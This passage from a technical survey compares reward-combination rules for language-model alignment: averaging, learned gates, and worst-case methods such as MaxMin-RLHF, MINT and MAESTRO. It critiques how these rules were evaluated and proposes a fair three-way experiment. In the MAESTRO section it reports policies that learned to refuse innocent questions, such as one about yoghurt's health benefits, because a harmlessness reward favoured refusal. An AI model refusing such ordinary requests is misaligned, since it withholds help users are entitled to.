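The equivalence doesn't hold for best-of-n sampling. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, B scores 0.73 and A scores 0.70, so best-of-n picks B whenever both are available. The mixture in the table is balanced because the drift penalty keeps the policy from always producing the response with the slightly higher score.

DPO can also lose the mixture if the higher-scoring response is always labelled as chosen. Huang and colleagues avoid this by labelling pairs at random, choosing the first response with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(R₁ − R₂). B is then chosen in only 50.7 per cent of its comparisons with A. At β = 0.05, DPO produces a policy that gives B about 1.8 times as often as A, which is the ratio in the table. A developer who wants the population-level optimum from DPO therefore needs labels sampled this way as well as the right weights.

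### MaxMin-RLHF: the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* was an early use of a population-level minimum for language models, taken over groups of annotators. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member.

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward model. Such a model fits the average preference of all annotators, weighted by the size of each group. For a group u that makes up a share η of the annotators, the distance between the parameters of the fitted reward and those of the group's own reward is at least

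$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

Here D bounds the size of the model's internal features and is unrelated to the D(w) above. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences. If one group prefers a response with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, ε is 0.8. ε(1 − η) is then 0.64 for a minority of 20 per cent and 0.16 for the majority, so the guaranteed mismatch is four times as large for the minority.

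A second bound translates this mismatch into a loss of reward for the group, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The proof outline squares the mismatch, which suggests that ε(1 − η) should also be squared, but the printed theorem has it to the first power. Either way, the result shows that training on one averaged reward gives some group less reward than its own best policy would. Any single policy for groups that disagree has this problem, including the max-min policy, so the theorem doesn't show that taking the minimum is the right way to share out the losses.

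The method first discovers the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that gives the highest combined probability to that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it and repeats both steps. In the larger experiments, all annotators were in the right group after the fourth round.

Policy training then repeats two steps. The algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward, then updates the policy to raise that group's reward, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each update targets only one group, but the target changes when another group's average reward becomes the lowest. In the idealized game with small updates, each group's share of the updates approaches its least favourable weight. If helpfulness and harmlessness in the drain example were two groups,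 about 59 of every 100 updates would target helpfulness.

In its first test, Chakraborty's group trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced long, positive reviews, while the max-min policy wrote short, positive ones.

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposing preferences. The table gives win rates against the untrained model, averaged over three pairs of groups. The accuracy column comes from one of those pairs and shows how often the single reward model matched the minority's preferences.

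| Training | Reward accuracy for minority (%) | Majority win rate (%) | Minority win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 42.0 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Max-min, separate rewards | – | 56.6 | 57.2 |

The accuracy column gives the clearest evidence. When the majority had only twice as many annotators as the minority, the single reward model already did slightly worse than chance for the minority. The win rates are weaker evidence about the effect of taking the minimum. Max-min learned its reward models from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where max-min leads by 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points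 for one pair of groups and 4 for the average of three pairs.

The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained on the average of the two separate reward models. The gain could therefore come mostly from learning the groups' preferences separately, rather than from taking the minimum.

### Taking the minimum while generating

A developer can also apply worst-case selection without training the policy. The simplest way is best-of-n with each response's lowest score as its combined score, which is a response-level rule. If the model gives A, B and C a third of the time each and the developer samples four responses, the method selects C with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent. It selects B 19 per cent of the time, and A only when all four samples are A, which happens 1 per cent of the time. The method can't improve on the responses it samples, and each additional response takes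 more compute.

RMOD (robust multi-objective controlled decoding) works on partial responses instead. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?*, RMOD leaves the language model unchanged and learns one value function per criterion, which predicts the final score on that criterion from the text written so far. At every decoding step, RMOD solves a small game between the criteria's weights and the probabilities of possible continuations to get new worst-case weights. The user doesn't have to state any preference between criteria.

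Suppose that each step adds a sentence and that the first sentence settles which of the three drain answers will follow. With β = 0.05, the game at that step has the solution in the earlier table, so the model still has a 31 per cent chance of starting on A. If it does, there are two equally likely ways to continue. Leaving out the warning leads to scores of 0.95 and 0.40, and adding it leads to 0.90 and 0.80. Harmlessness, the second score, is the lower of the two in both cases, so it gets all the weight, and the model adds the warning more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

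The weights can thus respond to a problem while there is still time to fix it. Early in a response, the value functions average over many possible endings, so the rule behaves like a prompt-level minimum. Towards the end, few endings remain, and the rule comes close to a response-level minimum. The protection depends on the value functions, since an omission they fail to predict doesn't change the weights.

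### MINT: choosing DPO pairs by the lowest score

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply the response-level minimum to DPO. For each turn of a conversation, they sample eight candidate responses and have a judge score each one on two criteria. The candidate with the highest minimum score becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. If two candidates have the same minimum, the one with the higher total ranks first. They discard the pair if the two minimums differ by less than 0.25. They leave the DPO loss unchanged. They present selecting by the minimum as the extreme case of a family of power means that begins with ordinary averaging.

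In the drain example, selecting by the weakest criterion chooses C and rejects A, whose minimum scores differ by just enough to keep the pair. Equal averaging would choose B and reject C, so the two rules push the policy in opposite directions on C.

The rejected response is not necessarily the most lopsided candidate, although Tu and colleagues describe it that way. A response that scored 0.30 on both criteria would be perfectly balanced, yet it would replace A as the rejected response.

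They tested the method on emotional support dialogues and on haggling over second-hand goods. In emotional support, the first criterion is how concrete and usable the help is, and the second is warmth, validation and timing. In haggling, the criteria are the seller's progress towards a good price and the warmth of the language. Each criterion is a weighted average of three items, and the minimum applies only between the two criteria. In emotional support, a response with full marks for validation and tone but none for timing still scores 0.70 on the second criterion.

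The emotional-support experiment started from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to imitate human supporters. The table compares this supervised model with the policy later trained from it, using 406 turns from 30 held-out conversations for the comparison.

| Measure | Supervised model | MINT |
|---|---|---|
| Average practical help | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Average emotional quality | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Population-level minimum | 0.47 | 0.71 |
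| Response-level minimum | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Average gap between the two scores | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The headline rise from 0.37 to 0.64 is at the response level. At the population level, the minimum rises from 0.47 to 0.71, so it would be a mistake to compare one policy's response-level figure with another's population-level figure.

The table also shows that about four fifths of the gain in the minimum came from a higher mean, and the rest from better balance between the two criteria. The minimum of two scores equals their mean minus half the gap between them. The mean rose by 0.215, and the narrower gap added 0.05. In negotiation, where training started directly from the Gemma-3-27B model, the response-level minimum rose from 0.583 to 0.657, and about 70 per cent of that gain came from a higher mean.

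Training on pairs chosen by average score could also have raised both criteria. Tu and colleagues compare the policy with the base model, the supervised model and human responses, but not with a policy trained on pairs chosen by averaging or by a gate. They had saved all the candidates and their scores to form pairs under any rule, so an averaging comparison would have needed only new labels and another DPO run. Without it, the results show that this pipeline improves on its starting model, but not that selecting by the minimum caused the improvement.

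The same Llama judge scored the training candidates and the final responses, so the results also don't show whether people would prefer the final responses. The claim that the policy is better balanced than human supporters has the same limitation.

In a harder test, each policy held a whole conversation with a simulated partner. The next table gives averages over all turns up to the stated number. The starting model is the supervised model for emotional support and the base model for negotiation.

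| Conversation | Minimum, starting model | Minimum, MINT | Gap, starting model | Gap, MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, 1 turn | 0.300 | 0.535 | 0.380 | 0.242 |
| Support, 5 turns | 0.274 | 0.524 | 0.302 | 0.240 |
| Support, 10 turns | 0.147 | 0.292 | 0.196 | 0.239 |
| Negotiation, 1 turn | 0.491 | 0.568 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| Negotiation, 4 turns | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Negotiation, 8 turns | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.292 | 0.296 |

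In emotional support, the policy trained with the minimum kept a clear lead over the supervised model throughout. Over ten turns, however, its scores were less balanced than the supervised model's, so its lead came entirely from higher scores. The base model, which had not learned from human supporters, had an average minimum of 0.315 over whole conversations, compared with 0.292 for the trained policy and 0.147 for the supervised model. The trained policy was far ahead of the base model on the first turn, but the two were level by the fifth. Its large gain over the supervised model is partly a recovery from damage that the supervised stage had done.

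In negotiation, the lead shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to almost nothing after eight. Tu and colleagues explain both patterns by arguing that the method helps in proportion to the starting model's imbalance, and that the negotiation model was already well balanced. Their negotiation figures don't fit this explanation, because the lead shrank while the starting model's gap grew from 0.218 to 0.292, leaving more imbalance to correct.

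### MAESTRO: an adversary that chooses the users

The last method, MAESTRO, comes from *Which Preferences to Train On?* and uses the worst case differently. It trains one policy for users who want different balances between criteria. Each user's weights appear at the start of the prompt, for example as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the policy's reward is the average of its scores on the criteria under those weights. An adversary selects the weights used in training, favouring those on which the policy currently performs worst.

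The worst case is therefore taken over users' preferences, and each user's responses are still scored by a weighted average. So in the drain example, an ideal policy would give every user either A or B, never C.

A lemma shows why training on an average user may be inadequate. Suppose a share ε of users have unusual preferences. One policy scores u for ordinary users and v for unusual ones, where v is no higher than u. Another scores u + Δ and v − Δ. The second policy's average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, but its score for the worst-served users is lower by Δ. If 10 per cent of users are unusual and Δ is 0.1, the average rises by 0.08 while the score for unusual users falls by 0.1.

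The lemma assumes that the gain and the loss are the same size, but an average can rise even when the loss is much larger. If 10 per cent of users are in the unusual group, the average rises as long as their loss per person is less than nine times the gain per person for everyone else. The same arithmetic applies to rare prompts. The lemma shows only that such a trade-off is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in training.

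MAESTRO draws user weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to one. With two criteria, its parameters (α₁, α₂) determine whether most draws are near the extremes, as with (0.5, 0.5), or near equal weights, as with (5, 5). Training begins at (1, 1), where all weights are equally likely, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts, generate responses and score them.
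2. Estimate how the expected weighted score would change if each α_i increased, and call this g_i.
3. Multiply each α_i by exp(−ηg_i), where η is the step size. This makes weights that lead to low scores more likely.
4. Draw new weights for 64 prompts and update the policy with PPO on the ordinary weighted rewards.

The method scores each response by how it compares with the other seven, so that a criterion with large raw scores doesn't dominate the second step. This makes the adversary less sensitive to the scale of the scores, but also less sensitive to their overall level. Eight equally harmful responses, for example, get the same relative scores for harm as eight equally harmless ones. The paper therefore calls the rule a heuristic motivated by the minimax problem, not an exact solution to it.

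The adversary is useful only because a single model can't serve every user perfectly after limited training. A policy that was optimal for every set of weights would be optimal under any distribution of users, though some users would still be harder to satisfy. In the drain example, the best attainable weighted score is 0.95 for a user who cares only about helpfulness, 0.90 for one who cares only about harmlessness, and 0.72 for one with weights of 0.59 and 0.41. An adversary facing an ideal policy would therefore settle on the same least favourable weights as in the population-level problem. The paper reports this pattern, with scores far higher at the extremes than near the centre, and rejects the assumption that a worst-case objective must concentrate on one criterion.

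The experiments used Llama-2-7B. The table gives the lowest and average weighted reward across the sets of user weights tested. Panacea is another single model that accepts user weights, but it trains on a fixed distribution of them and has a different architecture.

| Method | Harmless–helpful, worst | Harmless–helpful, average | Humour–helpful, worst | Humour–helpful, average | Summaries, worst | Summaries, average |
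|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.293 | 0.976 | 0.349 | 0.995 | −0.274 | 0.329 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 1.124 | 0.665 | 1.232 | −0.184 | 0.645 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.766 | 0.196 | 0.766 | −0.618 | 0.670 |
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.320 | 1.084 | 1.505 | −0.282 | 0.604 |

On the two dialogue tasks, MAESTRO greatly improved the worst result and also had the best average. It took 8.95 GPU-hours on the harmless–helpful task, while the other methods in the table took 18.5 to 20.4. Training a separate policy for each of 11 sets of weights took 102.

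Its worst result on summaries was slightly below that of both soups. The paper attributes this to a lack of conflict between the criteria, which leaves the adversary little to exploit. The two reward models for summaries agreed on 43.6 per cent of response pairs, close to chance, whereas those for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on only 26.1 per cent. A developer can measure this agreement before training to judge whether an adversary is likely to help.

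The methods in the table differ in much more than the adversary. A better test of the adversary replaced it with fixed distributions of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5) and left the rest of MAESTRO unchanged. Of the fixed distributions, (5, 5) did best for harmlessness and helpfulness and worst for humour and helpfulness. The adversary matched or beat all of them on both tasks, and its advantage was modest on the first and larger on the second. This supports adapting the distribution during training, although the paper only plots the comparison as curves and doesn't give separate scores for the worst-served users.

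The paper also scored the same responses with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO still did best, but on one dataset the check exposed a fault in the original harmlessness model. That model rewarded refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt, and every method had learned to refuse them when users put most of the weight on harmlessness.

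## Comparing the rules fairly, and what the comparisons show

The yoghurt refusals were discovered only when reward models not used in training scored the responses. A fair comparison of averaging, gates and worst-case selection needs the same kind of outside check, as well as the same starting point for every rule. Most published comparisons change several things at once, so a difference in results may have little to do with the rule.

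### What every rule should share

Each rule should receive the same criterion scores for the same candidate responses. If a gate weighs 19 heads while the minimum uses two judges, the test mostly compares the quality of the scores. The starting policy and the number of training pairs and tuning runs should match too. With DPO, a rule can unintentionally change the number of pairs. MINT dropped every pair whose minimums differed by less than 0.25, and applying the same cut-off to averages would drop different pairs.

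A learned gate needs labelled preference pairs, whereas an equal average and a plain minimum need none, so the gate may win because it had more data. A fair comparison fits every rule to the same pairs. For averaging, this can mean fitting one set of fixed weights, as in the ArmoRM comparison. For the minimum, it can mean fitting a constant for each criterion and adding it to that criterion's score, so that equal scores on different criteria are about equally acceptable.

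The choice of fixed weights matters because, with a drift penalty, maximizing the lowest mean score among the criteria is equivalent to training on some fixed weighted average. An equal average can therefore lose to that rule only because equal weights were a poor choice. When Wang and colleagues compared their log-sigmoid transformation with ordinary weighted sums, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the sums that did best on their evaluation measures. Choosing the baseline after seeing the results favours the baseline, so a win over it is more convincing. Choosing every rule's settings on validation prompts and using the test prompts only once is cleaner still.

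In reinforcement learning, two rules can optimize by different amounts at the same β. In the drain example, the equally weighted averages of the three responses span 0.095 and their minimums span 0.25, so the minimum pushes the policy about 2.6 times as hard against the same drift penalty. The comparison should therefore use several values of β for each rule and match policies that have drifted equally far from the reference model.

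The final judge should not have supplied any of the training scores, because some results on those scores are certain in advance. If all the rules choose from the same candidates, choosing by the minimum can't lose on the mean of per-response minimums, and choosing by the equal average can't lose on the mean score, because each rule picks the candidate that is highest on its own measure.

### Four results to report

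A single average can hide large differences. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with two responses that have different ratings for helpfulness and harm but the same combined reward. A comparison should report at least four results:

- the mean score over all criteria, with weights fixed before the test
- the lowest criterion mean, which is the population-level minimum
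- the mean of per-response minimums
- the result on the worst slice of prompts, where a slice is a group such as medical questions or requests in one language.

Suppose 98 per cent of prompts are about soup and 2 per cent are the drain question. Every rule selects the same soup answers, which score 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness. The rules differ only on the drain question, where they select B, A and C as before. For the slice, the table uses the mean of each response's lowest score.

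| Rule | Mean score | Lowest criterion mean | Mean of per-response minimums | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average (B) | **0.8382** | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.60 |
| Gate (A) | 0.8367 | **0.705** | 0.694 | 0.40 |
| Minimum (C) | 0.8363 | 0.699 | **0.699** | **0.65** |

Each rule comes first on at least one measure. The mean scores differ by less than 0.002. The gate's lowest criterion mean is higher than those of the other rules, even though the gate gives the dangerous answer to every drain question. Only the last column shows a difference that a developer would notice.

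Wang and colleagues, in their work on transforming rewards, also checked whether responses improved on the starting model in both helpfulness and harmlessness. This check is useful when the scales are doubtful, because it compares each response with the starting model on each criterion separately, without comparing helpfulness scores with harmlessness scores.

### Why published scores don't line up

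A gate is trained on preference pairs, so its developers test it on other preference pairs. This takes little compute because it requires only two scores per pair and no policy training. Worst-case methods are designed to raise the lowest score, so their developers train a policy or select responses, then report the lowest resulting score.

These measures have no common unit. ArmoRM's 89.0 on RewardBench is calculated from the share of pairs it ranks correctly, while MINT's 0.64 is an average on one judge's scale. Neither number predicts the other. For example, if annotators rank the drain answers B, then C, then A, equal averaging and the minimum both get two of the three pairs right, but they select different answers, with lowest scores of 0.60 and 0.65 respectively.

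Preference agreement also gives every pair the same weight, however serious the mistake. Ranking A above B on a drain question counts no more against a gate than choosing the slightly duller of two soup recipes. The lowest score, by contrast, can rise while people like the responses less, because it ignores everything above the minimum.

### DMoERM against ensembles

DMoERM (Quan, 2024) is one of the few systems tested on both agreement and optimization. It is now mainly of historical interest because its base models were small and the benchmarks have changed, but its comparisons still show how much the results depend on the baseline.

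Quan added the outer router because reward models were less accurate when trained on mixed data. A reward model trained only on role-play ranked 56.7 per cent of role-play pairs correctly, but adding chitchat and text-creation data lowered this to 52.0 per cent. The other two tasks also did best with their own data. The router is a small frozen classifier that sends each input to one of five task models, for text creation, role-play, objective questions, subjective questions and chitchat.

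Each task model has five or six experts, one per capability. For role-play, these include empathy, conversational sense and richness of content. Training has three phases:

1. Fine-tune a reward model on 60 per cent of the task's preference data.
2. Train one adapter per capability on labels from Ernie Bot.
3. Freeze the experts and train a two-layer network on the remaining 40 per cent to turn their internal vectors into one reward.

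Accuracy on held-out role-play pairs was 56 per cent after the first phase and peaked at 68 per cent in the third. The individual experts reached 80 to 86 per cent on their own capability labels.

The baselines were a single reward model and three ways of combining five reward models: their mean, their minimum, and an uncertainty-weighted score that subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean. All the models were trained on the same prompts and human rankings, over 98 per cent of them in Chinese. The table shows percentage agreement with human preferences for three sizes of base model.

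| Reward model | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 58.2 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Ensemble, mean | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 62.6 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 62.6 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| Capability experts, no router | 67.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Full DMoERM | 70.7 | 72.1 | 73.2 |

Quan describes the gain as 6 to 8 percentage points. With the smallest model, the lead over the best ensemble ranges from 5.9 points on role-play to 8.3 on text creation and objective questions. A little over half of the overall lead remains without the router, and the router adds another 3.6 to 3.7 points.

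The choice between mean and minimum made almost no difference, with gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points at every size. But the five ensemble members differed only by random seed, so we can't infer from this how taking the minimum over different criteria would compare.

DMoERM also had capability labels that the ensembles lacked. Quan therefore trained the version without a router on one sixth of the data, so that its six labels per pair, one overall and five for capabilities, added up to the ensembles' total. Its lead over the best ensemble fell from between 4.4 and 4.8 points to between 1.4 and 1.7. Quan considers this test too strict, because the extra labels slowed annotators by only about 10 per cent. If the methods are compared by annotators' time, the advantage may be closer to the larger figure. However, training one task model took about eight times as long as training a single reward model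 of the same size.

Quan then used the reward models to select responses by best-of-n and to train a policy with PPO. Best-of-n used up to 60,000 samples, a drift of about 10 by the usual formula. A larger reward model, fine-tuned on Quan's task data, scored the results on 500 prompts. Beyond about 8,000 samples, the ensembles overoptimized to varying degrees, while the capability experts' results held steady. The experts also did best in PPO training, which ran for 3,000 steps. In a human evaluation with 100 prompts at each of three checkpoints, the experts' win rate against the ensembles eventually reached about 87 per cent for best-of-n and 68 per cent for PPO.

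The human evaluation matters because the judge model was trained on the same task data as the reward models and could share their mistakes. However, all of these optimization tests used only role-play, so they compared one task's experts with the ensembles and did not test routing between tasks. A further test on AlignBench, a public Chinese benchmark outside the training data, used the version without a router. DMoERM therefore offers evidence that routing improves agreement, but none about what happens when a policy is trained against a routed reward.

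### MPO, rewarded soups and MaxMin-RLHF

The experiments in *MPO* come closer to comparing averaging with a worst-case rule on real criteria. Wang and colleagues divided a human preference dataset into equal parts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they trained one policy on each part with DPO. The rewarded soup combined these policies with weights of one third each. MPO combined the same policies through their output probabilities, using the least favourable weights. For MaxMin-RLHF, they took three reward models from a public repository, converted the rewards to z-scores and ran reinforcement learning.

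GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the untrained model. The table gives the three win rates in per cent, leaving out ties, and their average in the last column.

| Drift penalty and policy | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, rewarded soup | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
| β = 0.1, MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 | 50.7 |
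| β = 0.1, MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 51.2 |
| β = 0.5, rewarded soup | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| β = 0.5, MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| β = 0.5, MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

The equally weighted soup's lowest win rate was higher than MaxMin-RLHF's at both penalties, even though MaxMin-RLHF is designed to raise the lowest result. This is weak evidence against the worst-case rule, because MaxMin-RLHF used different reward models and a different training method. A reward model that scored helpfulness inaccurately would produce the same pattern.

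MPO and the soup share their component policies, so that comparison is fairer. At the lighter penalty, MPO's lowest win rate was 1.5 points higher than the soup's, but its mean win rate was 2.4 points lower. At the heavier penalty, both were about 3 points higher. But the two methods differ in how they combine policies as well as in their weights. A third arm, combining output probabilities with equal weights, would show how much the least favourable weights contributed. Sampling error also matters, because with 1,000 decisive comparisons a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

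One result is a reason for caution about the humour figures. At the lighter penalty, MPO gave the humorous policy a weight of nearly zero, so the combination consisted almost entirely of the helpful and harmless policies. Those two policies had humour win rates of 39.1 and 46.3 per cent on their own, but the combination reached 54.1 per cent. Combining output probabilities can produce behaviour that neither policy shows alone, but noise in the judges' verdicts could also explain the increase.

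A fair test needs a sweep over fixed weights, and a smaller experiment on film reviews included one. MPO learned a weight of 0.386 for positive sentiment, with the rest on brevity. Wang and colleagues compared this with fixed weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the learned weight did best on the max-min objective. The nearest fixed weight, 0.4, was only 0.014 away, so for a population-level minimum with two criteria, a short sweep would have found almost the same policy.

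### Linear, Tchebycheff and Lagrangian weighting

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, held many more factors constant. They trained the same small models on the same data with nine established ways of combining objectives, plus one of their own. Three of these methods are directly relevant to the choice between averaging and a worst-case rule.

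Linear weighting is averaging, usually with equal weights. Tchebycheff weighting goes by the largest weighted shortfall from the best value seen on each criterion. Lu and Jiang used a smooth version that gradually moves weight to criteria with larger shortfalls:

$$u_k \leftarrow u_k + \alpha\lambda_k\,(z_k - \bar r_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here z_k is the best score so far, r̄_k is the average score in the current batch, and αλ_k was about 0.1. If accuracy falls short by 0.7 and clarity by 0.1, the ratio of accuracy's weight to clarity's grows by about 6 per cent per step and doubles in about 12 steps. The rule is population-level because the shortfalls are batch averages.

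Lagrangian weighting maximizes one main criterion and sets a target average for each of the others. When a criterion is below its target, its weight rises by 0.01 times the gap at each step. When it is above, the weight falls, but never below zero.

On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, the criteria were constraint following, helpfulness and conciseness. Helpfulness was the word count divided by 150, capped at 1. The table gives averages over three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last two columns summarize the first three.

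| Rule | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.771 | 0.693 |
| Linear, weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 | 0.854 | 0.612 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.691 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.414 | 0.000 |

The worst-case rule had by far the lowest minimum score. Its policy produced one-token responses, which were fully concise but useless. By then the rule would have been shifting weight from conciseness to helpfulness, but when every sampled response is one token long, training cannot reward a longer one. The cause of the collapse is unclear, since linear weighting started with the same weights and avoided it. The Lagrangian rule scored best on constraint following but missed its conciseness target of 0.85 by a wide margin.

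The second row shows why a fair test must tune the weights in the average. Putting more weight on helpfulness raised the equally weighted mean from 0.771 to 0.854, so equal weights were not the best choice even for that measure. It also lowered the minimum from 0.693 to 0.612.

The conciseness scores are not strictly comparable across methods, because a response counts as concise if it is shorter than the running average of that method's own training responses. Two policies could therefore give identical answers and get different scores. The Lagrangian runs also had no drift penalty, while the linear and Tchebycheff runs had a small one.

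On MATH-500 mathematics problems, the worst-case rule looked better than linear weighting. With linear weighting, the accuracy of another 1.5-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.50 but ended at an average of 0.36 over three runs. In single runs, Tchebycheff and Lagrangian weighting both finished at about 0.44, with much longer responses. Training on accuracy alone reached 0.535, which suggests that the competing criteria caused most of the decline under linear weighting.

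The base model mattered more than the rule. Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference if one criterion falls well below its peak while another improves. Of 30 runs on MATH-500, 19 showed interference, and 18 of those used one of two Qwen2.5 models. The other used Qwen3 with linear weighting, and its accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak. When Lu and Jiang switched to GRPO, linear weighting no longer showed interference on Qwen3. Each setting was run only once. Accuracy was measured on 100 test problems, a fifth of MATH-500, so each measurement has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

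They also derive a condition for when training on a combined score s improves criterion k. For a small update of size η,

$$\text{change in } \mathbb{E}[r_k] \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(r_k, s)\big]$$

A criterion improves if responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on it. Suppose the policy gives responses A, B and C equally often, and the combined score s weights harmlessness and helpfulness equally. The covariance with s is then 0.0061 for harmlessness and −0.0028 for helpfulness, so training raises harmlessness and lowers helpfulness at first. The condition describes a single step. It correctly flagged helpfulness on IFEval, but on MATH-500 accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on almost no prompts.

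Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, is an adaptive average that raises a criterion's weight when its covariance drops below a target. On IFEval, it stayed within 0.03 of equal weighting on every criterion. On MATH-500, the result depends on the target. With a target of 0.15, the value in their list of settings, accuracy fell by 0.165 over three runs, compared with 0.149 for linear weighting. With a target of 0.40, it fell by 0.101, but the accuracy criterion ended with 74 per cent of the total weight, so the natural comparison would be a fixed weight of 74 per cent on accuracy.

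### The missing three-way experiment

A brief search found no study that tests averaging, a learned gate and a minimum on the same criteria. DMoERM uses a router and a minimum, but it takes the minimum over random seeds, not over criteria. None of the rules in *MPO* or in Lu and Jiang's study uses the prompt. The ArmoRM comparison includes fixed weights and a gate but no minimum, and *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* compares routers with single reward models and ensembles.

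The first stage of such an experiment needs no policy training:

1. Choose at least three criteria, including harmlessness, and score them with fixed models whose output doesn't depend on the rule.
2. Define the slices before looking at any results. One might contain questions about household chemicals.
3. Sample eight responses to each prompt from one policy, and let every rule choose among those eight.
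4. Fit the fixed weights, the gate and the minimum's added constants to the same preference pairs. Include an equal average and an unadjusted minimum to see what the fitting contributes.
5. Ask people to score the chosen responses on each criterion without telling them which rule chose which. Where two rules choose the same response, one set of scores serves for both.
6. Report all four measures with confidence intervals.

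The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference δ worth detecting and on s, the standard deviation of the difference between two rules' scores on the same prompt. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the slice needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. The table assumes that s is 0.25, which a pilot study should check, and that the slice is 2 per cent of all prompts. The last row uses the corresponding formula for two independent proportions.

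| Difference on the slice | Prompts in the slice | Prompts if sampled at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 in average score | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 in average score | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 in average score | 1,230 | 61,500 |
| Unsafe answers fall from 10 to 5 per cent | 430 | 21,500 |

A typical test set of 500 prompts would contain about ten from the slice. Collecting 200 slice prompts deliberately and adding about 1,000 others takes far fewer prompts than enlarging the test set until it happens to contain 200 from the slice. Overall results then weight the slice prompts by 0.02 and the others by 0.98. Testing all three pairs of rules with a correction for multiple comparisons raises the number of slice prompts needed from 200 to about 260.

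Picking the worst slice after seeing the scores makes that slice look worse than it is. With 20 equally good slices of 200 prompts each, and individual scores with a standard deviation of 0.25, the lowest slice's average would fall about 0.033 below the true average by chance alone. Half of the prompts should therefore be used to identify the worst slice and the other half to measure it.

In the second stage, the developer uses each rule to label the same number of DPO pairs from the shared candidates, then trains a separate policy on each rule's pairs. More test prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. In Lu and Jiang's main mathematics experiment, final accuracy under linear weighting had a standard deviation of 0.05 across three runs. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two rules would take about 16 training runs per rule.

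## When gates and averages go wrong

Until someone runs the three-way experiment, developers have to choose a rule partly based on how it might fail. Most failures of gates and averages follow from the arithmetic of a weighted sum, so developers can test for many of them before training a policy.

### Balanced responses that no weights can select

No weights can select C in the drain example, because the better of A and B always scores at least 0.72 and C never scores more than 0.66. We can also prove that C loses without checking every weight. A policy that gives A 35 per cent of the time and B otherwise has a higher average score than C on both criteria, so its weighted score is higher whatever the weights. That weighted score is an average of A's and B's weighted scores, so A or B must score at least as high.

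The argument works for any number of responses and criteria. Conversely, if no mixture of the other responses beats a response on every criterion, some set of weights makes that response at least a joint winner. With a helpfulness score of 0.65, C would need a harmlessness score of about 0.83 to win under some weights.

However, C may not be the right choice. A power mean can favour balance without relying only on the lowest score. It raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Ordinary averaging has p = 1, and the minimum is the limit as p falls towards minus infinity. With equal weights, B still beats C at p = −1, the harmonic mean. C overtakes B only below about p = −7.3, where a developer would have to be almost entirely indifferent to the stronger criterion.

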